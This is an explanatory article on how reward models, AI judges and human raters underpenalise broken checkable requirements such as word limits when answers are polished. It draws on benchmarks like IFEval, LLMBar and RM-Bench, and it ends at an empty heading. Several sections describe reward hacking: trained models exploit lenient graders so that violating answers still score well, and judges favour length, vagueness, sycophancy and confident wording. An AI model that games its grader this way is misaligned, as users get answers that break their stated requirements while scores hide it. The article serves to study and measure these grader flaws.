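# When reward models and AI graders favour polished answers over checkable requirements

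## How answers are scored in training, and what a checkable requirement is

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further with scores. The model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The grader can be a person. More often it is a *reward model*, which has learned from people's comparisons to give an answer a single number, or an *AI judge*, a general language model prompted to grade. For some properties, the grader can be a short program called a *verifier*. Developers also use these graders to rank finished models. All of them except the verifier may deduct too little when an answer reads well but breaks a requirement that a program could have checked.

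Take an invented case. A user pastes in a news article and asks for a summary of at most 50 words, without commas. One model answers plainly:

The council will close the Mill Street bridge from March to June. Engineers found rust in two supports. Buses will use the ring road. The repair costs two million dollars and the state pays half.

Another model writes with more grace:

> The council will close the Mill Street bridge from March to June because engineers found rust in two of its supports. Buses will take the ring road during the closure. The repair will cost two million dollars, and the state will pay half.

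The plain answer has 35 words and no commas. The elegant one has 71 words and eight commas.

A verifier for this request takes a few lines of code that split the text at the spaces, count the pieces, and search for a comma. The plain answer passes both tests and the elegant answer fails both. Training needs a number, and developers turn these verdicts into numbers in different ways. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Precision over Diversity*, give 1 to an answer that meets every constraint and 0 to any other. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, add up a weighted reward for each constraint, so a 45-word answer with one comma would still receive some reward. Neither method rewards good prose, so the word "bridge" repeated fifty times would score as high as the plain answer.

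A reward model takes the request and the answer and outputs one number. Suppose it gives 1.2 to the plain answer and 2.0 to the elegant one. We can't tell from those numbers whether the commas lowered the elegant answer's score.

An AI judge can work from a *rubric*, a list of criteria that it marks as met or not met. Suppose a rubric has five items of equal weight: the summary covers the closure and its cause, gives the cost and who pays, stays within 50 words, has no commas, and reads smoothly. The plain answer meets the first four and scores 4 out of 5. The elegant answer deserves 3, because it is too long and contains commas. If the judge overlooks the length, the two answers tie, and if it also overlooks the commas, the elegant answer wins with full marks. The judge can mark the criteria one at a time or all at once. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) treats separate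 judging as the primary mode, to avoid halo effects, in which a good general impression raises the marks on unrelated criteria.

### Hard constraints and IFEval

The word limit and the comma ban are *hard constraints*, which are requirements that a program can check. A *soft constraint*, such as a polite tone, needs a reader's judgement. Zeng and colleagues class valid JSON (a data format), a compulsory keyword and a limit of 100 words as hard, and a professional tone, concision and neutrality as soft. Whether a requirement is hard or soft depends as much on its wording as on what the user wants. A user who wants a short answer could write "be concise", which is soft, or "at most 100 words", which is hard.

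Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) made hard constraints a standard test in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. They argued that human evaluation is slow and hard to reproduce, that a model used as a grader may be wrong, and that an instruction like "write with a funny tone" has no clear standard. They therefore used only what they call verifiable instructions. Their benchmark, IFEval, has 541 prompts and 25 types of instruction, including both limits from the invented request. To make the prompts, they appended one to three random constraints to a base request, used a language model to find illogical combinations and rephrase the rest, and then edited every prompt by hand.

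In 2023, GPT-4 satisfied all the constraints in 76.89% of IFEval's prompts, and Google's PaLM 2 S did so in 43.07%. By 2025, Pyatkin and colleagues called IFEval saturated, with many models scoring above 80%, some of them as small as 2 billion parameters. They suspected that models had overfitted to its 25 constraint types, so they built IFBench, with 58 new ones, to test this.

Verifiers make mistakes too. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that must end with a set phrase in a postscript. If a model puts the phrase in bold, a simple text match fails the answer because of the asterisks. They therefore add a second, loose score, which passes an answer if any of eight versions of it passes, including versions without the formatting marks or without the first or last line. The loose score passes the email, but it can also pass an overlong answer by dropping its first line, so they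 keep the strict score as the main one. Zeng and colleagues checked a set of verifiers against the labels of three human experts. They describe the verifiers as near-perfect ground truth and report 96% agreement with the experts, yet the verifiers caught only 81.2% of the answers that the experts judged non-compliant. A checkable requirement is therefore one that a program can decide nearly always and the same way every time, which is still far more reliable than any judgement of tone.

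### From comparisons to a score

A reward model gets its numbers from pairs. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick one, for whatever reasons raters have. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual construction: developers take a pretrained language model, remove its final output layer and put in a layer that produces a single number. They then fit that number, r, to the raters' choices with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

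P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the elegant answer scores 2.0 and the plain one 1.2, the difference is 0.8. Since e^−0.8 is about 0.449, the probability that a rater prefers the elegant answer is 1/1.449, or 0.69, so the model predicts that 69 raters in 100 would choose it. Training minimises the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. The loss is 0.37 if the rater picked the elegant answer and 1.17 if the rater picked the plain one. In the second case, the update shifts the scores more strongly towards the rater's choice.

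The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both would not change any prediction. Liu and colleagues accordingly warn that one can interpret a fitted reward model only through the comparisons it implies. So no score from a reward model means "unacceptable", as a verifier's zero does.

The effect of a broken constraint is easiest to see when the score is a weighted sum of the answer's features. Fitting the model is then a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. The regression gives a broken word limit and graceful prose weights on the same scale, choosing the weights that best explain the raters' past choices. If the broken limits subtract 0.6 from the elegant answer's score relative to the other answer's, and the prose adds 1.4, the elegant answer scores 0.8 higher.

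### Three uses of a score

The simplest way to use a grader's scores leaves the model unchanged. In *best-of-n* selection, the model writes n answers, the grader scores them, and the user gets the one with the top score. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested 113 reward models this way, with 16 answers per prompt. A reward model's average score on their benchmark correlated at 0.87 with the quality of its picks across a range of tasks. The correlation was weaker for IFEval, which tests checkable instructions such as word limits, so a reward model that picks well in general may not be the best at picking answers that obey them. A larger n also makes a flawed grader more likely to pick a bad answer. Suppose one answer in ten breaks a requirement but is so polished that the grader would rank it above every answer that complies. The chance that such an answer wins is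 34% with four candidates and 81% with 16. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the general problem as a fall in true quality, past some threshold of selection pressure, while the grader's score keeps rising.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) changes the model itself, without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that an answer's reward can be written as β log(π/π_ref), where π is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, π_ref is the probability under a frozen reference copy, and β sets how far the two may drift apart. The full expression has one more term, which takes a great deal of computation, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt and so cancels in the difference that the Bradley-Terry formula uses. Each update pushes the probability of the preferred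 answer up and that of the other answer down, with a bigger push when the model has the pair in the wrong order. The updates depend on the label, so if a rater chose the elegant summary, the model learns its 71 words and eight commas along with its good prose. A program can supply the labels instead. Pyatkin and colleagues built pairs for 31,751 prompts, with the preferred answer meeting every constraint and the other breaking at least one.

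*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes a group of answers to one prompt, 64 of them in the original experiments. A grader scores each answer, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean score and divides by its standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines whether training makes the answer more or less likely, so an answer becomes more likely only if it scores above the group's mean. Suppose the group has eight answers to the invented request and two of them keep both limits. With a verifier's all-or-nothing reward, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the two compliant answers each get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. If a lenient judge also passes three of the six violations, five answers score 1 and each gets +0.77, including the three violations.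 If the judge passes all eight, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. A grader that doesn't prefer violations can therefore still do damage by failing to distinguish them from compliant answers. The same arithmetic applies to rewards that add a verifier's verdict to a reward model's score, where the term that varies more within the group has more influence on the advantage.

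### Counting missed violations

How lenient a grader is depends on which of its mistakes you count. The table gives invented counts for a grader that checked 200 answers against a word limit. Forty of the answers break the limit.

| | Judge marks "broken" | Judge marks "kept" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit really broken | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Limit really kept | 4 | 156 | 160 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

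*Recall of violations* is the share of non-compliant answers that the judge marks as non-compliant, here 16 of 40, or 40%. *Precision of violations* is the share of answers marked non-compliant that really are, here 16 of 20, or 80%. This judge seldom marks a compliant answer as non-compliant, but it misses most violations.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a judge catches broken constraints. The judge is right on 172 of 200 answers, or 86%, but a judge that marked every answer "kept" without looking would still reach 80%. *MCJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges on instructions with several constraints, likewise found that strong accuracy over all constraints did not imply equally strong detection of the rarer failures. For training, the most important errors are the 24 answers wrongly marked "kept". They receive the full reward despite breaking the constraint, so a model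 that learns to write more answers like them will still score well.

### Why a penalty might be too small

Suppose a grader does prefer the elegant summary. That one preference is compatible with three explanations, and they call for different repairs.

The grader may have missed the violation, meaning that its output would be the same whether the answer had 71 words or 50. One can test for this, without the grader's overall impression interfering, by asking only whether the constraint was met, on answers already known to satisfy or violate it. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of constraint following in longer conversations, tests its candidate judges this way. It had models write two answers per case, one meant to satisfy a constraint and one meant to violate it, checked a subset by hand, and measured each judge's accuracy separately on the two groups. Accuracy on the violating group is the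 share of violations the judge catches. A reward model outputs only a score, so it cannot answer such a question. One can add a forbidden comma and see whether the score changes, but if it doesn't, the model may lack the information or may have it and give it no weight. Training a small classifier on the reward model's internal features would help distinguish these cases.

The grader may also detect the violation but give more weight to the answer's other merits. To test for this, researchers can collect the pairs in which the grader, asked directly, correctly marks the elegant answer as too long, and then ask it which answer is better overall. If it still picks the elegant one, the cause is not a failure to detect the violation. No experiment on the grader alone can show whether it gives the length limit *too* little weight, because that depends on what the user needs. A 71-word summary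 is useless if it goes into a form that cuts off after 50 words, but it may be acceptable if the user meant "something short" and the extra words make it read better.

The remaining possibility is that style swayed the judgement, either by earning more credit than readers would give it or by affecting the verdict on something else. Testing this means holding compliance and content fixed and varying only the style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) provides a template. They had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, such as length, list formatting or jargon, then rewrite the result back, so that both versions carried the traces of rewriting. They showed the pairs to four reward models, three AI judges and human raters. Across five features, the models' choices went against the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The human baseline matters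 because people may share a model's strong preference for a feature. The models preferred the list-formatted version 89.5% of the time, but people liked the lists too, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs.

When marks on different traits rise and fall together, that is weaker evidence than it seems of a halo effect, where one impression sways several marks. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of AI essay scoring, found correlations of 0.48 to 0.79 between judges' marks on different traits, largely because good essays tend to be good in several ways. The average was 0.26 on a measure meant to exclude those real differences between essays. That average also changed so much with the calibration method that the paper calls comparisons of halo between differently calibrated studies uninterpretable.

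If a reward model gives 0.6 to a plain answer that meets a constraint and 1.4 to a polished one that breaks it, the model could be giving too little weight to the constraint or too much to the prose. A single pair of answers cannot show which, so a test has to vary the two properties independently. *RM-Bench* (2024) does this for correctness. It presents both right and wrong answers in a concise style, a detailed style and a detailed style with Markdown formatting, and scores reward models separately on comparisons where the wrong answer has the more attractive style. A similar test for constraints would use four summaries, with a compliant and a non-compliant version in both plain and polished prose. A grader that misses violations would score the compliant and non-compliant versions alike in both styles. A grader that detects violations but gives them little weight would score the compliant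 versions higher, but by less than the difference between plain and polished. If polish affects how the grader judges compliance, it would catch the violation in the plain summary but miss it in the polished one.

The invented request would be a poor choice for that experiment. Graders tend to like longer answers, so a 71-word answer to a 50-word request breaks the constraint and also gains polish. Commas pose much the same problem, because they come with the subordinate clauses that make sentences flow. Forbidding a letter would work better, because a writer can usually swap one word for another with little change to length or rhythm.

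## What human raters reward and overlook

Reward models learn from people's choices, so errors that raters overlook probably have little effect on the models' scores. Three studies, covering factual errors, length and style, show what raters notice and what sways them, and two also compare people with models. None isolates the effect of hard constraints, because none had raters compare similar answers that differed only in whether they met one.

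### Which errors lower a rating

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were human-written reference texts. One group of crowd workers checked each text for ten types of error: harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, overstepping what a chatbot can do, repetition, refusing a reasonable request, irrelevance, factual errors, misstating information from the request, self-contradiction, and failing to meet "any formatting or length requirements from the prompt". A separate group rated the same texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

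The researchers then fitted a Lasso regression, a linear model that sets the weights of weak predictors to zero. Each weight estimates how far the overall rating falls when an error is present. Refusals lowered ratings most, while factual errors and misstatements of the request had much smaller weights. The four rarest error types had weights of zero. Hosking (2024), in *Navigating biases in human feedback for AI training*, explains that three of them (harmful content, bad grammar and overstepping) had no weight because the data contained practically no such errors. A weight of zero therefore doesn't mean raters would tolerate a harmful answer.

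The formatting category was a poor measure of hard constraints. Crowd workers marked formatting errors in about 2.6% of the texts, or roughly 23 of the 900. Most of these errors are very unlikely to have been broken word limits, since the how-to prompts were just "Can you tell me how to…?" and the summary prompts ended with "Generate a summary:".

The regression also can't show why factual errors lowered the overall ratings so little. The people who gave those ratings never reported which errors they had seen, so they may have missed the false claims, or noticed them and not minded much. The group that checked for errors also gave overall ratings afterwards, and for almost every error type these ratings tracked the errors more closely than the other group's did. This suggests that attention plays a part and that raters give an error more weight when asked to look for it.

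Raters also did not judge different types of error fully independently. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues showed some raters an answer that the model had written for a different prompt. The raters rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as containing more factual errors, although changing the prompt does not make an answer's statements less true. The researchers suspect a halo effect, in which raters' first impressions influenced their other judgements.

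### Confident wording hides factual errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to write cautiously or assertively, and in simple or complex language. Crowd workers marked errors in 1,500 answers, and the three researchers carefully checked 300 of them to estimate the true error rates. The cautious instruction raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so the main results exclude refusals.

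| Instruction | Factual errors: crowd / researchers | Misstatements of the request: crowd / researchers | Formatting errors: crowd / researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% / 12.5% | 8.5% / 14.6% | 9.0% / 4.2% |
| None | 4.3% / 20.3% | 5.0% / 15.2% | 3.2% / 0.0% |
| Assertive | 2.2% / 24.6% | 2.6% / 19.3% | 2.0% / 0.0% |

The researchers found the most factual errors in the assertive answers, fewer in those written with no instruction, and the fewest in the cautious answers. The crowd's order was the reverse. Even if every error the crowd marked was real, the crowd caught about 9% of the factual errors in the assertive answers, compared with 21% in those written with no instruction and 57% in the cautious ones. Complex language had no comparable effect on how often the crowd marked factual errors.

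The researchers' own figures are based on about 60 answers per instruction, before refusals. The rise from 20.3% to 24.6% therefore amounts to two or three answers and could easily be chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much too wide to be chance. Hosking acknowledges that the researchers were not neutral experts, but argues that their stake in the study made them check carefully.

This is good evidence that style can change how a rater judges other qualities of an answer, but it doesn't establish that style affects judgments of checkable requirements. Hosking and colleagues report that assertiveness had no significant effect on the crowd's formatting marks, but their own check of assertive answers found no formatting errors, so the crowd had almost no errors to miss. Style might still affect judgments of checkable requirements, because counting words takes effort, as checking facts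 does, and a rater who trusts a confident answer may not bother.

### Does training on ratings make models more assertive?

More assertive answers got higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. Llama 2 13B, which had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), sounded more assertive than Command 52B at the same quality rating. Hosking and colleagues infer from this that RLHF, which trains a model against a reward model fitted to people's choices, may raise assertiveness more than quality.

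The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and it is weak. The two models differ in size, maker and training data. Command was also trained on preference scores, though by a different method, so the comparison includes no model without preference training. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere, which makes Command. The correlation also doesn't show whether sounding confident raises an answer's ratings, since people may perceive good answers as more confident.

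In a more controlled experiment, by contrast, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026, *Reward Bias Substitution*) trained a small Llama 3.2 model with GRPO against a recent reward model, and its stated confidence did not change. The experiment tested only one model and one reward model, but it shows that preference training doesn't always make a model sound more confident.

Recent reward models still favour confident wording. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, added phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers and left others blunt. All five reward models they tested preferred a blunt wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. When the correct answer was the hedged one, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average.

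### Length

Hosking and colleagues found that people tend to prefer longer answers, at least until the answers become repetitive. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) tested whether AI judges have a stronger preference for length than people do. They had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 choose between pairs of conversations that people had already compared. The models mostly agreed with people who had picked the longer answer, but agreed much less with people who had picked the shorter one. Error rates differed by 33 percentage points for GPT-4 and 43 for GPT-3.5. Some of that difference could come from noisy labels, because each pair had only one label. If the longer answer is really better in 70% of pairs and raters choose wrongly in 20%, whatever the lengths, then mistakes make up 37% of the labels favouring shorter answers and 10%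 of those favouring longer ones. Even a perfect judge would then show a difference of 27 points.

Reward models' preference for length has changed since the two 2023 studies. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on correct solutions to school mathematics problems, each in a normal and a padded version. An older model scored the padded versions higher. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, now penalise length and sometimes score a short wrong solution above a long correct one. A bias towards length can favour an answer that exceeds a word limit, while a bias against it can favour a 200-word answer when the user asked for at least 300.

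### Where people and models agree, and where models exaggerate

The rewriting experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues used 100 questions for each of five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and vagueness. Three people voted on each pair of answers. The four reward models were all trained on a public collection of 80,000 preference pairs, and the AI judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

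People and models both favoured lists in that experiment. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, likewise found strong biases towards lists, bold text, links and emojis in human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models. A developer who trains against such graders will get more lists, but the reward model is not the only source of the bias.

People and reward models each chose the more agreeable version about half the time, but they disagreed on 40.6% of the pairs, not much below the 50% expected by chance. The AI judges favoured agreeableness more than people did, choosing the more agreeable version 75% to 85% of the time.

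The reward models picked the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, against 33.7% for people, and the jargon-heavy version in 47.5%, against 20.9%. But the agreement score that Bharadwaj and colleagues report implies that people voted unanimously on only about one in six of the length pairs, so some of the disagreement between models and people must be noise in the human votes.

The exaggeration was clearest for vagueness. The reward models chose the vague answer about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs, which is worse than chance. The AI judges also chose vague answers far more often than people did. In one example, which asked how researchers have studied the generation of clarifying questions, people preferred an answer that named particular methods, while the reward model preferred a survey of broad headings with little detail under them.

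There are two reasons to treat that result with some care. The researchers cast the human votes themselves because the questions needed specialist knowledge, and they had chosen the topic because a preference for vagueness there would be a clear flaw. In the published example, the vague answer is also a bulleted list while the specific one is plain prose, so the model's bias towards lists may have contributed.

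Newer judges differ from people in other ways. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), all three AI judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, favoured answers that focus on concrete structures and measurable processes over ones that embrace flexibility or uncertainty, while people leaned the other way. The judges' preference fits the reward models' bias against hedging, though it doesn't look like a bias towards vagueness.

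### How much comes from the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the pairs used to train the reward models. Human raters preferred the answer with a list structure 65.5% of the time when the other had none, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. These figures don't measure how much of the models' bias the raters' labels caused, and the researchers don't estimate it.

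The explanation works best for structure, where the labels clearly lean the same way as the models, and poorly for length. On the rewritten pairs, greater length correlated at −0.09 with people's choices and +0.67 with a reward model's. Length correlated about as weakly with the training labels as with people's choices, so a reward model that simply copied those labels would have shown little preference for length. The preference might come from the underlying pretrained model, or from some other feature that often goes with length.

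### Correcting a reward model with counterfactual pairs

Whatever the preference's source, more training data can change it. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer showed a given feature. They had GPT-4o rewrite the losing answer to add the feature, for instance by filling it with jargon, and kept the original winner, so the answer with the added feature lost in each of these pairs. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature. For the structure and jargon features, they also included some ordinary pairs.

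On average, the models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Results varied widely between features, as the table shows in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals.

| Feature | Change in how often models chose the exaggerated version | Change in disagreement with people |
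|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to +0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to +6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |

The improvement in agreement with people is distinguishable from chance only for vagueness and jargon. The models chose the longer version less often but hardly agreed with people more. Agreement may even have got worse for structure and sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the reward models had not been choosing structured or sycophantic versions more often than people did. The method has no built-in stopping point, because every new pair teaches the model to prefer the version without the feature, even when readers like the feature.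 Deciding which features to correct therefore requires first knowing how often people choose them.

Correcting a reward can also shift its bias from one feature of the answers to another. When Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty to the reward in their GRPO experiment, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 170, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. They think the penalty discourages hedging because it takes extra words, and reward models then score the blunter answers as confident. They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can show whether a bias has disappeared or shifted, so researchers have to examine what a model writes after training on the corrected reward. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested their corrected reward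 models only on existing answers, so their tests would not have detected such a shift.

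## Test pairs in which the polished answer is the wrong one

Good answers are usually well written too, so a judge that rewards only polish will often pick the right one. To test whether a judge does more than that, researchers build pairs in which the better-written answer is wrong. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* with LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 pairs, each with one answer that follows the instruction and one that deviates from it.

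The researchers wanted labels that didn't depend on taste. Annotators of two earlier collections had agreed with each other only 63% and 66% of the time, partly because in many pairs neither answer was better. In one discarded pair, the instruction was to write a yes-or-no question, and the answers were "Did you have lunch today?" and "Did you attend the meeting?" The researchers took 100 "natural" pairs from such collections, rewriting them where necessary so that one answer was objectively better. In the other 319 pairs, called "adversarial", they designed the wrong answer to attract a careless judge. Two team members who had not curated the pairs then labelled a sample of 80 and agreed on 94% of them.

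### Four ways to build a misleading answer

For the largest adversarial group, Neighbor, the researchers searched a dataset for a second instruction that resembled the original but asked for something else. A weak model answered the original, and a stronger model or a person answered the second. One instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. The right answer is just "96", while the wrong one explains the general formula without giving the number.

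The GPTInst pairs work similarly, except that GPT-4 wrote the second instruction and ChatGPT answered it. In one, the user asks what "smaller fish to fry" means, and the wrong answer fluently explains "bigger fish to fry". For GPTOut, the researchers told GPT-4 to write an answer that looked correct but was unhelpful. This group is small because GPT-4 usually failed, writing either a correct answer or an obviously bad one. The researchers wrote the Manual pairs themselves. In one, the user asks what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. The right answer is a single sentence about an independence referendum, and the wrong one describes the region and its politics at length without mentioning the vote.

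Most of these wrong answers respond to a different question, and a short program couldn't detect that. LLMBar's main set therefore provides little direct evidence about word limits or forbidden letters.

The researchers then filtered the candidate pairs using four ChatGPT-based judges. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, giving eight votes per pair, and the researchers dropped a pair if most of its votes were right. They checked the remaining pairs by hand and corrected some. The weak model had originally given the cube's area as 144.

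### What the filter does to the scores

The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in percent with two prompts, one that only asked for the better answer and one that added rules for judging. The adversarial average weights the four groups equally.

| Pairs | Number | Plain prompt | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 100 | 93.5 | 95.5 |
| Neighbor | 134 | 64.2 | 78.7 |
| GPTInst | 92 | 76.6 | 86.4 |
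| GPTOut | 47 | 76.6 | 77.7 |
| Manual | 46 | 75.0 | 80.4 |
| Adversarial average | 319 | 73.1 | 80.8 |

With the plain prompt, ChatGPT scored 32.0% on the adversarial pairs and Llama 2 70B scored 32.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Two reward models and a related preference model scored between 31% and 38%.

ChatGPT's score is low partly by design. Suppose a judge flips a coin for each of the eight votes. The filter removes every pair on which five or more votes were right, and the votes on the remaining pairs are right only 39% of the time, so the judge would seem to prefer polished answers even though it has no such preference.

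That can't explain Llama 2's score, because Llama 2 wasn't used for the filtering. It must share some of ChatGPT's mistakes, so the wrong answers mislead more than one judge. But the filter also selects for shared mistakes, so the adversarial scores don't estimate how often a judge fails on ordinary answers. On the natural pairs, ChatGPT scored 79% and Llama 2 scored 77%.

The two human labellers agreed on 95% of the adversarial pairs in their sample, but their task was to pick the answer that better followed the instruction, and the plain prompt didn't give GPT-4 that criterion. GPT-4's 80.8% with rules is the fairer comparison, and it is still about 14 points lower.

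### Did GPT-4 miss the violations or outweigh them?

The prompt with rules has three. The first tells the judge to consider how faithfully an answer follows the instruction before considering helpfulness, detail and so on. The second says an answer should contain no more and no less than the instruction asks for. The third tells the judge to avoid bias, such as favouring whichever answer comes first. The 7.7-point gain comes from all three rules together, not from the change of priority alone.

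GPT-4's errors were mostly not random. It chose the wrong answer in both orders on about 21% of adversarial pairs, a figure calculated from its accuracy and how often it kept its verdict when the order changed. The rules reduced this to about 15%.

The model and the answers stayed the same, so GPT-4 was evidently able to recognise the fault in at least some of the pairs it first got wrong. It may have noticed the fault and given it little weight, or it may not have looked for it. The improvement with the rules doesn't show which, because telling a judge what matters also tells it what to check. The gains were 14.5 points for Neighbor and 9.8 for GPTInst, where the wrong answer responds to another question, but only 1.1 for GPTOut, where GPT-4 had tried to hide the fault. This difference hints that the rules worked by changing GPT-4's priorities, which shouldn't help much with a fault it can't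 find, but GPTOut's 47 pairs are too few to support a firm conclusion.

In a side experiment on arithmetic, GPT-4 compared two worked additions in base 9, one of which had wrongly used base-10 sums. With the rules alone, it chose correctly 21.3% of the time. When it also wrote its own solution and a list of questions to check before judging, this rose to 93.5%. The rules were in the prompt both times, so the difference came from having something to check the answers against.

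When Zeng, Yu and colleagues kept the rules but had GPT-4 explain itself before giving a verdict, its average on the adversarial pairs fell from 80.8% to 76.6%. They observed that the explanations often leaned more strongly towards the superficially better answer.

### Eighty-nine pairs that a program could check

The same paper has a smaller test on hard constraints. The researchers started with an ordinary instruction, a weak model's answer and a better-written reference answer. They looked for a constraint that the weak answer satisfied and the better one broke, such as having exactly 23 words, not containing the letter "f", or ending with a particular word. They added this constraint to the instruction, called it the "first priority", and said that the answer could sacrifice quality to meet it. They chose the final 89 pairs by hand and don't mention filtering them with ChatGPT.

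With the rules, GPT-4 scored 46.6%. It was right in both orders on 31 pairs, wrong in both on 37, and changed its verdict with the order on 21. Its best score with any prompt was 55.6%, with one that also had it write its own answer and checking questions first. With the rules alone, ChatGPT scored 28.1%, Llama 2 scored 21.3% and Google's PaLM 2 scored 19.1%.

On the 89 pairs, GPT-4 probably failed in many cases to notice whether an answer met the constraint, and then chose the better-written one. Scores of around 20% are consistent with a judge that almost never notices. The judges are less likely to have thought the constraint unimportant, since the instruction ranks it above everything else. GPT-4 could also put an instruction ahead of quality when the conflict was plain. In another test, it correctly preferred an unhelpful answer 97.5% of the time when the instruction asked for one.

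This evidence is still indirect, because nobody asked the judges directly whether each answer met its constraint. The judges all date from 2023, and some of the constraints are odd, such as one that fixes the 8th word as "eggs" and the 17th as "pepper".

### Newer judges on LLMBar

LLMBar, the main test, is becoming too easy for strong judges. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a harder benchmark for judges of instruction following, compared five judges on the older tests and described LLMBar as approaching saturation.

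Small judges still score lower. *VERA* (2026), which trains judges of 8 and 14 billion parameters, reports 65.0% and 70.2% on the adversarial pairs, compared with 59.6% and 57.1% for the stronger baseline at each size. Even the larger judge scores below what GPT-4 did in 2023 with a plain prompt. This matters for training, where developers may use a small judge because there are so many answers to grade. Saturation on the main set also doesn't show how well strong judges count words, because most of the wrong answers in that set have a different kind of fault.

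### RM-Bench varies style and correctness separately

In LLMBar, the wrong answer often comes from a different and better writer, so the two answers differ in many ways. *RM-Bench* controls these differences more closely in its chat section, where GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong answers. To make a wrong answer, the researchers showed GPT-4o 23 examples of how to corrupt a sentence with a false detail, and had it do the same to a correct answer. Human annotators confirmed that the original was accurate and that the altered version contained the error. GPT-4o then removed the Markdown formatting from each answer to make a plain detailed version, and summarised that to make a concise one.

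These are factual errors. None of the chat pairs tests whether an answer keeps to a word limit or avoids a particular letter, so the results show how graders weigh style against accuracy and apply to hard constraints only by analogy.

Each prompt has a right answer and a wrong answer, both written in three styles, which gives nine comparisons. In the three normal comparisons, both answers have the same style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists the three hard ones: a concise right answer against a detailed wrong one, a concise right answer against a formatted wrong one, and a detailed right answer against a formatted wrong one. The three easy comparisons reverse these, so the right answer has the richer style.

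In one published example, a reward model gives a score of 4.48 to a correct sentence describing Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes the sentence false but lowers the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false sentence raises its score to 4.66, above that of the correct sentence.

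In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), who also built a test of constraint pairs, ran a range of graders on the chat section. The table gives each grader's accuracy in percent.

| Grader | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward models** | | |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 82.7 | 35.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 78.0 | 31.8 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 77.5 | 25.1 |
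| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 76.7 | 34.6 |
| internlm2-20b-reward | 74.4 | 26.1 |
| internlm2-7b-reward | 72.6 | 19.9 |
| **General models** | | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.7 | 50.1 |
| o3-mini | 76.0 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4o | 71.4 | 27.9 |

The chat section is small (*RM-Bench* gives its size as 183 prompts in one place and 129 in another), so gaps of a few points between graders mean little. Every grader's score drops by far more than that from normal to hard.

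### Why a score below chance points to style

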